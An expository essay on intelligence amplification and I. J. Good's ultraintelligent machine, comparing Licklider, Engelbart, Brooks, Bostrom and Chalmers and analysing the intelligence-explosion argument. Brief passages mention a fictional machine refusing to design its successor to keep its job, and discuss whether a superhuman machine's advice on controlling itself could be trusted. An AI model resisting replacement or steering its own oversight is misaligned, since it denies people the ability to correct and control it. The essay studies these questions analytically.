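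Language was a harder problem, because instructions to a computer specified every step, whereas people tell each other what they want done. A driver leaving Boston for Los Angeles knows the destination and works out most of the route on the way. Licklider saw two ways to let people give computers goals. Programmers could prepare a stock of routines for the user to call up by name, or they could write programs that worked out how to reach a stated goal. The second kind of program is close to Ashby's amplifier, so Licklider's partnership would have benefited from progress in the research usually presented as its rival.

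### An interim before machines think alone

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. One program was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar mistakes. He was willing to concede the distant future to machines alone, partly to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", among whom he counted himself.

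Before that there would be a fairly long interim, perhaps 10 years and perhaps 500, in which people and computers together made the main intellectual advances. He expected it to be the most creative and exciting period in human history. Independent machines would come after this partnership, but he did not argue that the partnership would produce them, and nothing in the paper requires it to.

### The person, the tools and the training

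Engelbart says in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that people who function well in modern society are already augmented. Someone with the same senses, muscles and brain who grew up without cars, telephones or committees could not drive through traffic, phone a colleague or call a meeting. That person would be just as intelligent but would lack the means that other people had learned to use.

Engelbart sorted these means into four kinds. Artefacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers. Language covers the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them. Methodology covers the methods and strategies a person uses to reach a goal. Training makes the person skilled enough to use the other three. He called the combination of person and means an H-LAM/T system (Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology in which he is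 Trained) and proposed to study and redesign it as a unit.

Engelbart imagined a writing machine to show why he would not study the tools separately. It prints in special ink, and when the writer runs a hand-held stylus along a printed line, the machine types the line again. At first this only saves retyping. But a writer who can easily rearrange old drafts can also put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later, follow more complicated lines of argument, and keep files that would previously have been too much trouble. An owner who kept writing the old way would miss most of the benefit.

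Engelbart expected that if the market were left to itself, new equipment would usually arrive slowly and differ little from the old, and people would adjust their habits gradually. He thought a research programme that redesigned tools and methods together could make progress much faster.

### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart suspected that how people physically handle symbols affects both their language and their ability to think. He called this the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who had argued that the structure of a language limits its speakers' view of the world. Inventing a better tool to test the hypothesis was difficult, so he and his colleagues made writing harder by tying a pencil to a brick. They compared the results with typewriting and ordinary handwriting (Engelbart, 1962).

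Writing with the brick was slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to make the letters larger. Writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. Engelbart then asked how civilisation would have developed if no better writing tool had been possible. He thought record-keeping would have been different, and so would commerce and government. Fewer people would have tried long calculations or carefully reasoned arguments on paper, and written symbols would have required less movement.

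The test showed only that a clumsy tool makes writing harder. A change in thinking would appear only after years of use, and the claims about civilisation were conjecture. Engelbart claimed only a little intuitive support for his hypothesis.

The brick is more useful as a reminder that the "unaided" person is hard to identify. A society that had only ever written with pencils tied to bricks would regard an ordinary pencil as an amplifier. Similarly, anyone who measures what a computer adds to a person usually starts from a person who already has paper, arithmetic and a written language, which are also inventions.

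### How Engelbart changed Ashby's term

People joked during the study that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. He rejected the term at first because he wanted to match existing human intelligence better to the problems, rather than make people more intelligent. He changed his mind after considering where the intelligence in a computer lies.

A programmer can break a sophisticated program into statements, and each statement into basic machine commands. A machine designer can then show which units carry out the commands, and other engineers can continue down through logic circuits to transistors. No one finds a component at any level that contains the intelligence. Engelbart concluded that it must come from the organisation of the parts, or "synergism", in which parts working together achieve more than the sum of what each does separately. He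 thought human intelligence must arise from nerve cells in the same way.

If so, organising a person's abilities together with tools and methods could produce more intelligence without changing the brain. Engelbart therefore accepted the term "intelligence amplification" for something that shows more of "what can be called intelligence than an unaided human could". The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, and the language, artefacts, methodology and training are the amplifier.

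Engelbart compared a person who has tools with one without them, whereas Ashby had compared a machine with its designer. Engelbart offered no measure of the gain, and he said that existing theory was inadequate for evaluating a whole system, so researchers would have to experiment.

Ashby insisted that any extra selection must come from somewhere, and the term "synergism" names the gain without explaining its source. One possible source is other people's earlier work, as in Ashby's telephone example, where the directory's compilers had done most of the work beforehand. Much of Engelbart's augmentation works like this. A language, a table of logarithms or a method of book-keeping gives one person the results of other people's thinking. It can help someone do far more than they could alone, but it does not by itself produce anything beyond what those people knew between them.

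### Bootstrapping

Engelbart recommended that researchers begin by augmenting computer programmers. Programmers already used computers, they could work alone on large, realistic problems, and it was easy to check whether their programs worked. Above all, the research required a lot of programming, so any tool that helped programmers would help the laboratory build the next tool.

Engelbart wanted to give the work to a group of four to six people, or to several such groups. They were to become better at whatever programming their own research required. They should build quickly and roughly, use each improvement at once and leave careful experiments for later. If they saw no clear gain after a year or so, they should bring in more scientific methods. Once the idea had proved itself, one group, which Engelbart described as "lifting itself by the bootstraps", would go on improving the researchers'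 tools while another adapted them for outside users.

Engelbart expected a similar loop inside each person's work. Better ways of handling symbols would help people form better concepts, which would let them organise methods that had been too complicated for them. These methods would in turn improve how they handled symbols. He thought that most people, when they first considered computers as an aid to thought, imagined only one round of improvement and so missed most of the possible gain.

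How far such a loop goes depends on whether the gains shrink. Suppose each round makes the researchers 10 per cent more effective. They would be about 2.6 times as effective after ten rounds and about 117 times as effective after fifty. If each gain after the first is instead half the previous one, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Engelbart wrote that the first group's research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely", but he had no data to show which case was more realistic. The economist Robin Hanson later considered whether such a plan could lead to explosive growth. One reason for doubt is that the people in the loop have to learn each new tool, and their brains do not improve from one round to the next.

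The most impressive numbers in Engelbart's report come from a fictional guide called Joe, who shows the reader around an augmented laboratory of the future. Joe estimates that three people working together with computer aid are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Nobody had measured this, because no such laboratory existed.

Joe's computer is not very intelligent either. His colleagues call it the Clerk and think it much less intelligent than any human assistant they would hire. Even in this story about amplifying people, though, the person sometimes follows the machine's procedure. When Joe wants to name and define a new concept, the program guides him through the process for a minute or so. It displays one question after another and works out a definition from his answers, so Joe does not have to remember the rules of the analysis.

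### The 1968 demonstration

On 9 December 1968, Engelbart and his group demonstrated a working system, NLS, at a computer conference in San Francisco. A commentary on *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* says the demonstration was live and lasted 90 minutes. Engelbart sat at a screen with a keyboard, a mouse and a keyset, a small device with five keys pressed in combinations to enter characters. He typed a shopping list, rearranged it into categories, and then showed his errands on a map, where he could point at a stop to see what he had to do there. He also followed links from one piece of text to another. Later, he and a colleague in Menlo Park, about thirty miles away, worked on the same displayed text while talking over a sound and video link.

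The audience saw that a computer could respond quickly enough for a person to think with it, as Licklider had wanted. Engelbart's group also used NLS to write its own documents and programs, so bootstrapping had at least begun. But the demonstration could not show that NLS made other people better at solving hard problems, because the people using it had built it, and nobody at the conference compared NLS users with equally able people using paper.

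Most of Engelbart's awards honoured his technical achievements, although technology was not the main focus of his research, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*. The fate of his inventions fits his prediction about the market. Millions of people took up the mouse, which anyone can learn in a few minutes, but the keyset, which needs practice, never became nearly as popular. People bought the artefacts that suited their existing habits without adopting much of the methodology and training.

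### Good's "biomechanical" partnership

Engelbart's report cites a 1958 article in which Good speculated about close cooperation between a person and a computer. Good later wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that, until someone builds such a machine, perhaps the best intellectual feats will come from people and machines working very closely together. Others called this relationship "symbiotic", but he thought "biomechanical" more appropriate. He recalled that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper".

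Good's example was chess. He thought a player could already use a computer quite effectively in this way, and that the results would be much better if programmers designed chess programs for close cooperation from the start. The machine is faster and more accurate at routine calculation, and the person has more imagination. A player might think of sacrificing a knight and have the machine work through the replies before deciding whether the final position was worth the loss.

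Good then weakened his own distinction. He said that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, and that many ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. A program containing the master's routines might therefore look imaginative, even to the programmer. He thought similar points applied to other kinds of thinking. If he was right, the person's share of the work shrinks whenever somebody finds a routine for another part of it, and Licklider's division of labour describes the computers of 1960 rather than a permanent difference between people and machines.

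Good also worried that a machine might occasionally beat a grandmaster without thinking, by using an opening trap stored in its memory. He proposed shuffling White's back row before each game, keeping the bishops on squares of opposite colours, and arranging Black's pieces to match. This gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, too many for memorised openings to help much.

Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, and he thought that what the partnership between people and machines had achieved by about 1980 would encourage donors to make large grants for further development. On this account, amplification in the augmentation sense helps bring about ultraintelligence mainly by attracting money. It might also supply useful tools, but Good did not claim that the partnership would gradually turn into an ultraintelligent machine.

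### Brooks's claim

Licklider and Good both expected machines working alone to overtake the partnership between people and computers. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, disagreed. In *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (1996), he claimed that at any level of technology, a mind and a machine together can beat a mind-imitating machine by itself. He abbreviated this to "IA > AI", using IA in the augmentation sense.

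Because the claim covers every level of technology, one counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a kind of very challenging problem on which the best machine working alone does at least as well, over many trials, as the best team of a person and a machine. Both sides would need equally advanced technology and the same amount of time, and the person would have to be free to overrule the machine. The chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 does not qualify, because Kasparov played without a computer. A new program's victory over a team using an old one would not qualify either.

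Brooks said that the team can win, so a draw is enough to refute him. The weaker claim that a team need never do worse than the machine is nearly impossible to disprove, because a person can always submit whatever the machine proposes. But that claim would be true even if the person contributed nothing. Real teams can do worse, since people sometimes overrule the machine's correct answers. A defender of Brooks could then say that a better person or a better way of working together would have won. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree before the test on who is in the team and how it will work.

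### Better than whom?

Licklider mainly compared the partnership with a person working alone, expecting it to perform intellectual operations "much more effectively than man alone can perform them". He also hoped it would "think as no human brain has ever thought". That is vague as a claim to surpass everyone, because a new way of thinking could be better for some problems and useless for others, and Licklider still relied on an ordinary person to judge the results.

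Engelbart also compared the augmented person with the same person unaided. He hoped that people would understand problems faster and better, and would solve some that had been insoluble before. He doubted that intelligence was what limited a person's effectiveness, and saw no reason why the gains could not be as large as those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. An augmented person might outdo every unaided human at some tasks but have no advantage over others with the same tools, just as an aeroplane passenger travels faster than the best runner but no faster than everyone else on board.

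Good set a higher standard, since the "best intellectual feats" had to be better than anything that people or machines of the time could do separately. But he was describing particular feats, whereas his ultraintelligent machine had to excel at every intellectual activity.

Brooks compared the team of person and machine only with the machine alone, not with other people. His claim could be true of a team that no expert would consult, provided that the machine did even worse on its own. It could be true of an ultraintelligent machine only if a person could improve on the machine's work. By Good's definition, the machine would already be far better than that person at forming hypotheses, noticing errors and judging results, which were the jobs Licklider had given to the human partner. The person might still know things the machine had not found out, including what he or she wanted from it,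 but once the machine had that information, it is hard to see how the team could still do better than the machine alone.

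## Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine

Good expected people working with computers to produce the best intellectual work until somebody built a machine that could do better alone. He spoke about such a machine in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963, and finished a first draft of his paper that April. In the version published in 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He did not explain this wording further, and whether a particular machine qualifies depends on how one reads it.

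### The wording

"Any man however clever" means that the machine has to beat every individual human being. Write M(a) for how well the machine performs an intellectual activity a, and h(a) for how well a person h performs it. The definition then requires:

M(a) ≫ h(a) for every person h and every activity a

Under Good's definition, the machine must far surpass the best human at each activity. It must outdo the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, even though these are different people.

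The definition is less clear about whether "any man" includes people who do not exist yet. If the specially bred geniuses of Good's 1962 essay count, nobody could be sure that a machine had passed the test, because a cleverer person might be born later. A usable test can only count people who have already been born.

Good gives no unit for "far surpass", and IQ cannot serve as one, for the same reason that Ashby's IQ of a million made little sense. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add that some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and that the range keeps changing as technology advances. They therefore propose an absolute measure. It uses rewards, much as psychologists test animals with food, because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions. The measure adds up the rewards that a system would earn across a huge variety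 of environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. A system could get a high total while failing completely in a few environments, so even a very high score would not show that a machine surpasses people in "all" intellectual activities, as Good's definition requires.

Some activities also have a best possible performance. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can far surpass a careful ten-year-old at the game. Taken literally, Good's definition would therefore exclude every possible machine, which he can hardly have intended. The sensible reading is that the machine must be far better than any person wherever there is room for improvement.

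The word "all" sets a high standard, but it means Good doesn't have to combine different abilities into one measure of intelligence. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has to assume that intelligence is a single quantity comparable between systems, and he admits that somebody might deny this. Suppose a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at judging people, while a person scores 50 at both. The machine is ahead by 55 to 50 if the two abilities count equally, but the person is ahead by 50 to 37.5 if judging people counts three times as much. A machine that scores 90 at both is ahead however the abilities are weighted, so people who disagree about what intelligence is could still agree that it is more intelligent.

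"Can" in Good's definition refers to ability, not willingness. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. That machine could still be ultraintelligent.

### Hard cases

A machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except writing jokes would fail Good's definition. It would still count as a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where the philosopher Bostrom (1998) requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in "practically every field". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) refers instead to "every significant cognitive domain", so whether the machine qualifies depends on whether writing jokes is a significant domain.

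A machine that lacked only one skill might still be able to design better machines, as Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to do. It could do so without a sense of humour, but not without skill in engineering. An editorial note printed after the 1962 essay suggests a more serious gap, since human scientists may get useful clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The note gives the poor example of psychical research, where a perfumer's sense of smell would have been better.

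A machine's abilities are unlikely to reach the human level all at once. Notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which discussed Bostrom's 2014 book, point out that the first machine to match people at every mental skill would in practice be much better than people at many of them. By the time it matched people at the last skill, it might have been far better than them at others for years.

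A harder case is an average human mind that runs a million times faster. It would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds and seventy years in about 37 minutes, so it would need a way to avoid ageing. Such a mind would far surpass anyone at tasks that require only patience, such as checking a long calculation. It is uncertain whether it could outdo Newton at physics, because thousands of years of study might make up for its lack of talent, or it might keep missing the same idea.

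Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind is not more intelligent just because it is faster. Good seems to have thought something similar. In 1962 he described machines that would quickly translate languages and write music and poetry, but mostly without inspiration by the standards of gifted people. He presented this as a disappointing outcome that people might have to settle for. A fast average mind would therefore qualify as ultraintelligent only if its extra time eventually led to work better than the best human work.

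Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his 1998 definition, although a research institute can do things no individual can, such as designing a particle accelerator. He said such groups are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5*, another set of notes for the reading group, makes a similar point with the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person. The company may have been cleverer than an individual when it planned its security, but that could have taken months.

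A second reason an institute of people fails Good's definition is that it is not a machine. Good noted that human committees have to communicate by speech, which is slow, whereas linked computers could exchange information so quickly that they acted as one machine. If the links were tight enough, he thought, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. A thousand programs that divide up a problem and share their results could therefore count together as a single candidate for the ultraintelligent machine.

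Bostrom lists notepads, spreadsheets and visualization software among the aids that raise a person's "effective intelligence". But a person with a computer is not a machine, and usually has no great advantage over other people with the same computer. Good's phrase "any man" is also ambiguous, because he did not say whether the human competitor may use tools. A competitor allowed to use the candidate machine could copy its answers, so no machine could ever far surpass that person. Without any tools, the competitor would lose even to a pocket calculator at arithmetic. The fairest comparison is probably with an expert who has the usual tools of their field but no access to the candidate machine.

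Good had read that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being, and he joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. A whale is not a machine, and there is no evidence that it has the level of ability his definition requires. The standard is human intellectual activity, and whales are not known to do things such as prove theorems or write books. The joke is a useful warning against judging intelligence by the number of components, which Good came close to doing when he estimated how large his machine would have to be.

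### The machine Good expected

Good gave no design for the machine, but he expected it to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time. The computers of the early 1960s did one operation at a time and left most of their parts idle, which he thought very wasteful. He expected electronic components to become about a million times faster than neurons, but thought that speed alone would probably not make up for how much the brain did at once. He was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may need many spare ones, so a machine with reliable parts might manage with far fewer operations.

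The main part of the machine would be a very large artificial neural network. Wiring so many units together would be difficult, so Good suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two nearby units would be connected if they were tuned to the same or nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger. Reinforcement would work by improving the tuning. The network would have an ordinary computer for routine calculation and a large store of information to consult.

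In 1962, Good wrote that teachers would bring the machine up rather like a child, starting with demonstrations and reinforcement and adding conversation later. He thought the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. Building one with a baby's potential would then mostly require many times more money. Programmers of his day had worked in the opposite order, teaching computers to play draughts without having produced anything with a lizard's general ability to cope with its surroundings.

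The machine would have to be fluent in ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good also thought that natural language, or something like it, might be essential to scientific imagination. He hoped the network would learn meanings through reinforcement, as children do, so that engineers would not have to solve every problem of meaning first. He developed his "subassembly" theory partly to explain how the network could do this.

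The theory builds on the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for up to half a second. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups whose neurons are more closely connected. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and influence which assembly comes next. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies.

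His example was a person reciting the digits of pi. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. Different digits follow 5 at different points in pi, so the assembly for 5 cannot by itself determine what comes next. But if subassemblies still carry traces of the last six digits, the sequence 415926 is enough to call up the next digit, 5.

Good thought that recall was the most nearly magical part of human memory, and that imitating it would be a big step towards ultraintelligence. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and a conventional computer of the time would have had to search long lists to find which words went together. A network would store the associations in its connections, so a few clues could activate the right memory directly.

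Meaning mattered to Good because it saves storage. If people can express each idea in a hundred different sentences, a machine that stored the sentences separately would need a hundred entries for each idea and 10,000 links (100 × 100) for each pair of associated ideas. A machine that stored meanings would need only one entry for each idea and one link for each pair. Good admitted that the hundred was a pure guess, but the saving is large for any number of that order.

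The subassembly theory was speculative, as Good acknowledged. His general design resembles later systems more closely than the details do. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips and learn from language and reinforcement, but engineers built them without tiny radios or Hebb's assemblies.

### What the machine would be worth

Such a machine would be very expensive, so Good tried to estimate its value. He cited Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, roughly three years of Britain's national output at the time. Good used this sum as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a thousandth of a Keynes to build it.

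| | In Keyneses | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes | 1 | 10¹¹ |
| Ultraintelligent machine | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Likely budget | 10⁻³ | 10⁸ |

The project breaks even if the chance of success, p, multiplied by the value of the machine equals the cost:

p × 10⁶ = 10⁻³, so p = 10⁻⁹

A budget of £100 million would therefore be worth spending for one chance in a billion. Good's own figure for this chance is garbled in the online transcription of his paper, where it appears as "108" followed by a note to check the superscript. If he wrote 10⁻⁸, he required ten times the break-even chance.

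The result depends almost entirely on the million, for which Good gave no calculation. With a large enough payoff, the same arithmetic would justify funding nearly any scheme, because nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Good did not need such small probabilities, since he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before 2000.

A more serious problem is that Good called the sign of the value "uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. Suppose a successful machine is worth a million Keyneses with probability q and otherwise does a million Keyneses' worth of harm. Its expected value is (2q − 1) × 10⁶ Keyneses, and the break-even chance of success becomes 10⁻⁹/(2q − 1). If q is 0.75, that is two in a billion, which hardly changes the argument. If q is 0.5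 or less, the project is not worth any money, and below 0.5 a higher chance of success makes the project worse.

Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. The doubling was a guess. Human brains give it some support, since Newton's was made of the same materials as everyone else's and was not much bigger, but an ultraintelligent machine would have to far surpass Newton too.

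### "Docile enough"

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso limits the claim that people could then stop inventing. It is not part of the definition, so a hostile machine could also be ultraintelligent. Chalmers quotes the passage at the start of his paper but stops just before the proviso, so a reader who knows only his version would think Good was more confident than he was.

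The proviso is also odd because it relies on the machine for advice about controlling it. Only a machine that was already fairly docile would give that advice honestly, and people would have trouble checking it, since the machine would be far better than they are at finding flaws in a plan. In 1962, Good had also proposed an outside control. He wanted there to eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably decide to join together. That would prevent a war between them but would not make the combined machine obedient.

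### Superintelligence, AI++ and AGI

Bostrom's "superintelligence" is the later term closest to Good's. Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, so it could include an enhanced brain as well as a computer. It also names scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, while Good wrote only of "intellectual activities".

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, each of which has an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo) describes a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence* (Leo and Pablo) describes many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. *Quality superintelligence* (Pablo and Leo) describes a system at least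 as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

*Superintelligence 5* uses the example of looking up a fact to show how speed differs from numbers. A person working ten times as fast would find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. More people help most when a task divides into parts. The notes also report Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so all three could accomplish the same things in the end. But Good's definition concerns what a machine can already do, so a fast but ordinary mind would not count as ultraintelligent merely because it might one day build something that was.

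Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's "far surpass" requires more than AI+, but not necessarily as much as AI++. Good's definition is stricter in another respect, because it covers every intellectual activity, while an AI++ could have one weak skill if its overall intelligence were high enough.

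AGI is usually a lower standard, since it requires only roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work. Definitions vary a good deal, and the notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group* raise the question of which humans the machine has to match, and at what. They suggest that if the standard is taking over the jobs most people used to do, farm machinery may have met it long ago, because almost everyone once worked in farming.

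| Term | Compared with | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Every individual human | Far better | All intellectual activities |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | The best human brains | Much smarter | Practically every field |
| Speed superintelligence (Pablo) | A typical human mind | Much faster | Whatever that mind can do |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | Any | Overall intelligence |
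| AI++ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | As that person exceeds a mouse | Overall intelligence |
| AGI (usual sense) | Humans in general | About equal | Most intellectual work |

### Amplification without ultraintelligence, and the reverse

An amplifier in Ashby's sense can be limited to a single field. A Go program that learns by playing against itself is an example, since it can beat its programmers and even the world champion. But it is far from ultraintelligent, because it can't do other intellectual tasks, such as writing a letter.

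A machine could be ultraintelligent without amplifying intelligence, though this is harder to picture because the first ultraintelligent machine would presumably have human designers and surpass each of them. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. If one of them built an exact copy of itself, the copy would be ultraintelligent because it would far surpass every human being, but it would not amplify intelligence because it would select no better than its designer.

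The first ultraintelligent machine might not be a clear case of amplification either. Thousands of people could help design it, and together they might solve some problems that it could not. The machine would then far surpass any man, as Good required, but if all its designers together count as its builder, it would not surpass its builder in every respect.

### The strongest systems of late 2026

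Good wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for other work that needed a huge memory but only a modicum of intelligence. The strongest systems of 2026 can do more than this, since they can also solve hard mathematical problems.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard, research-level problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers. A system that solved all of them would have a broader command of mathematics than any one person, but it might not outdo the best specialist in any field.

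New theorems would be stronger evidence, but they are harder to judge. A computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving, and specialists would need time to compare new results with the best human work in each field. Even a decisive lead in mathematics would cover only one of the activities in Good's definition.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. If a system did better with extra software attached, the better score would count under Good's definition, because he treated supporting equipment as part of the machine. But even a perfect score would show only that the system had matched people on this test, and Good required a machine to far surpass them.

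These systems also still depend on people to decide what to work on. An ultraintelligent machine could too, since a docile one would work on whatever its owners chose. But needing help with the work itself would count against a system being ultraintelligent, because a machine that far surpassed every researcher would gain little from their corrections.

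## The argument for an intelligence explosion

People design machines by thinking, so a machine that far surpassed everyone at thinking would also be the best designer of machines. Good inferred that it could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still, and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Each step would be amplification in Ashby's sense, because each machine would find designs that its designer could not.

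### How Good's argument changed

Good (1959) made the argument in a few lines of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture. He wrote that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. This might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

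The 1962 essay describes the route in more detail. Good thought that once engineers had got from lizard-level to baby-level intelligence, a small percentage more money would buy a "baby Newton" or better. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This would lead to an "explosive development in science", by which he meant far faster progress than ever before. If a machine selfishly refused to design its replacement, people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

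The small percentage is doubtful, because nobody knows why there are so few Newtons. In a note to the essay, Good considered whether brains above a certain size become impossible to organise, as companies and countries can, and end up "mentally unbalanced". He preferred explanations that apply only to bodies. The head may be about as large as it can be without making a person top-heavy, and neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals. If he was right, engineers could go further than evolution did, but if large brains are too hard to organise, engineers would face the same problem.

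In his 1965 paper, Good changed the argument in two ways. His 1962 version described an explosion of science, which could happen if a great many machines of ordinary scientific ability worked day and night. An intelligence explosion also requires the machines to keep getting cleverer. The 1965 version also starts from a machine that is already ultraintelligent, so it cannot explain how people get the first one. For that, Good relied on money and on the guess about doubling the price that he made in his reply to Bowden. The 1962 version is more relevant to whether amplification can lead to ultraintelligence, because it starts from less intelligent machines.

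### Five premises

Written out in full and started from a machine only a little better than people, the argument is:

1. People can build a machine somewhat more able than themselves.
2. Making machines more able is itself intellectual work.
3. A more able machine does this work better.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next.
5. Nothing else blocks the process.

If all five are true, ability will keep rising until it is far above the human level.

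Good's argument starts from the premise that designing machines is intellectual work, which is hard to deny. As Chalmers spells out the argument, a machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the machine it designs, and so on.

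This reasoning gives the direction of change but not its size. Chalmers therefore adds a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that means a hundred times human intelligence, and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough.

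The meaning of "a hundred times" depends on the scale, as Chalmers admits. Suppose one measure of ability rises tenfold at each step, from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The logarithms of those scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so on that scale the gains shrink from 100 per cent to 50 and then 33. Whether returns diminish therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. It is probably best to measure a machine by how much it speeds up the research, since that drives the next step.

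Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, because better programmers can write programs that program even better. Other abilities will also explode if they increase with it. He finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. The argument leads to an ultraintelligent machine only if ability in every intellectual activity increases with programming ability, which is a strong assumption.

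The last premise covers what Chalmers calls "defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the explosion. He concludes only that superintelligence will come if none of these prevents it. He is unsure how to classify a shortage of resources, which could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the machine never had the capacity. The later debate about chips and experiments is largely about this case.

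### A method that someone can extend

Good assumed that whoever could build a human-level machine could build a better one by spending more. Chalmers points out that this depends on how they built the first one. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain onto a computer has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

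Programs are different, since people can improve nearly every program ever written. Someone who trained a machine to human level could look for a better learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers does not find it very plausible that human intelligence happens to be the maximum, or that no easy path leads upwards from it, though a sceptic could still claim either. The Go programs that beat the world champion support Chalmers, but only in the case of Go.

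The method behind today's leading systems has been extendible so far. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. This is evidence that there was plenty of room for improvement, but because people did most of the work, it is not evidence that the machines could have made the improvements themselves.

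### How fast the gains shrink

Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains shrink, like those from Engelbart's tools, and the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, even though every machine designs a better one. With a steady 10 per cent, ability doubles roughly every seven generations without limit. A critic can therefore accept that machines will go on improving machines for ever and still deny that any of them will be far beyond us. So the argument depends mostly on the premise that the gains do not shrink too fast.

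Growth without a limit is not enough for an explosion either, because it can be too slow. Suppose ability rises by 10 per cent in the first generation, then by 10/2 per cent, 10/3 per cent, 10/4 per cent and so on. The gains shrink towards zero slowly enough that ability eventually passes any given level, but it takes more than 600 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to increase a hundredfold.

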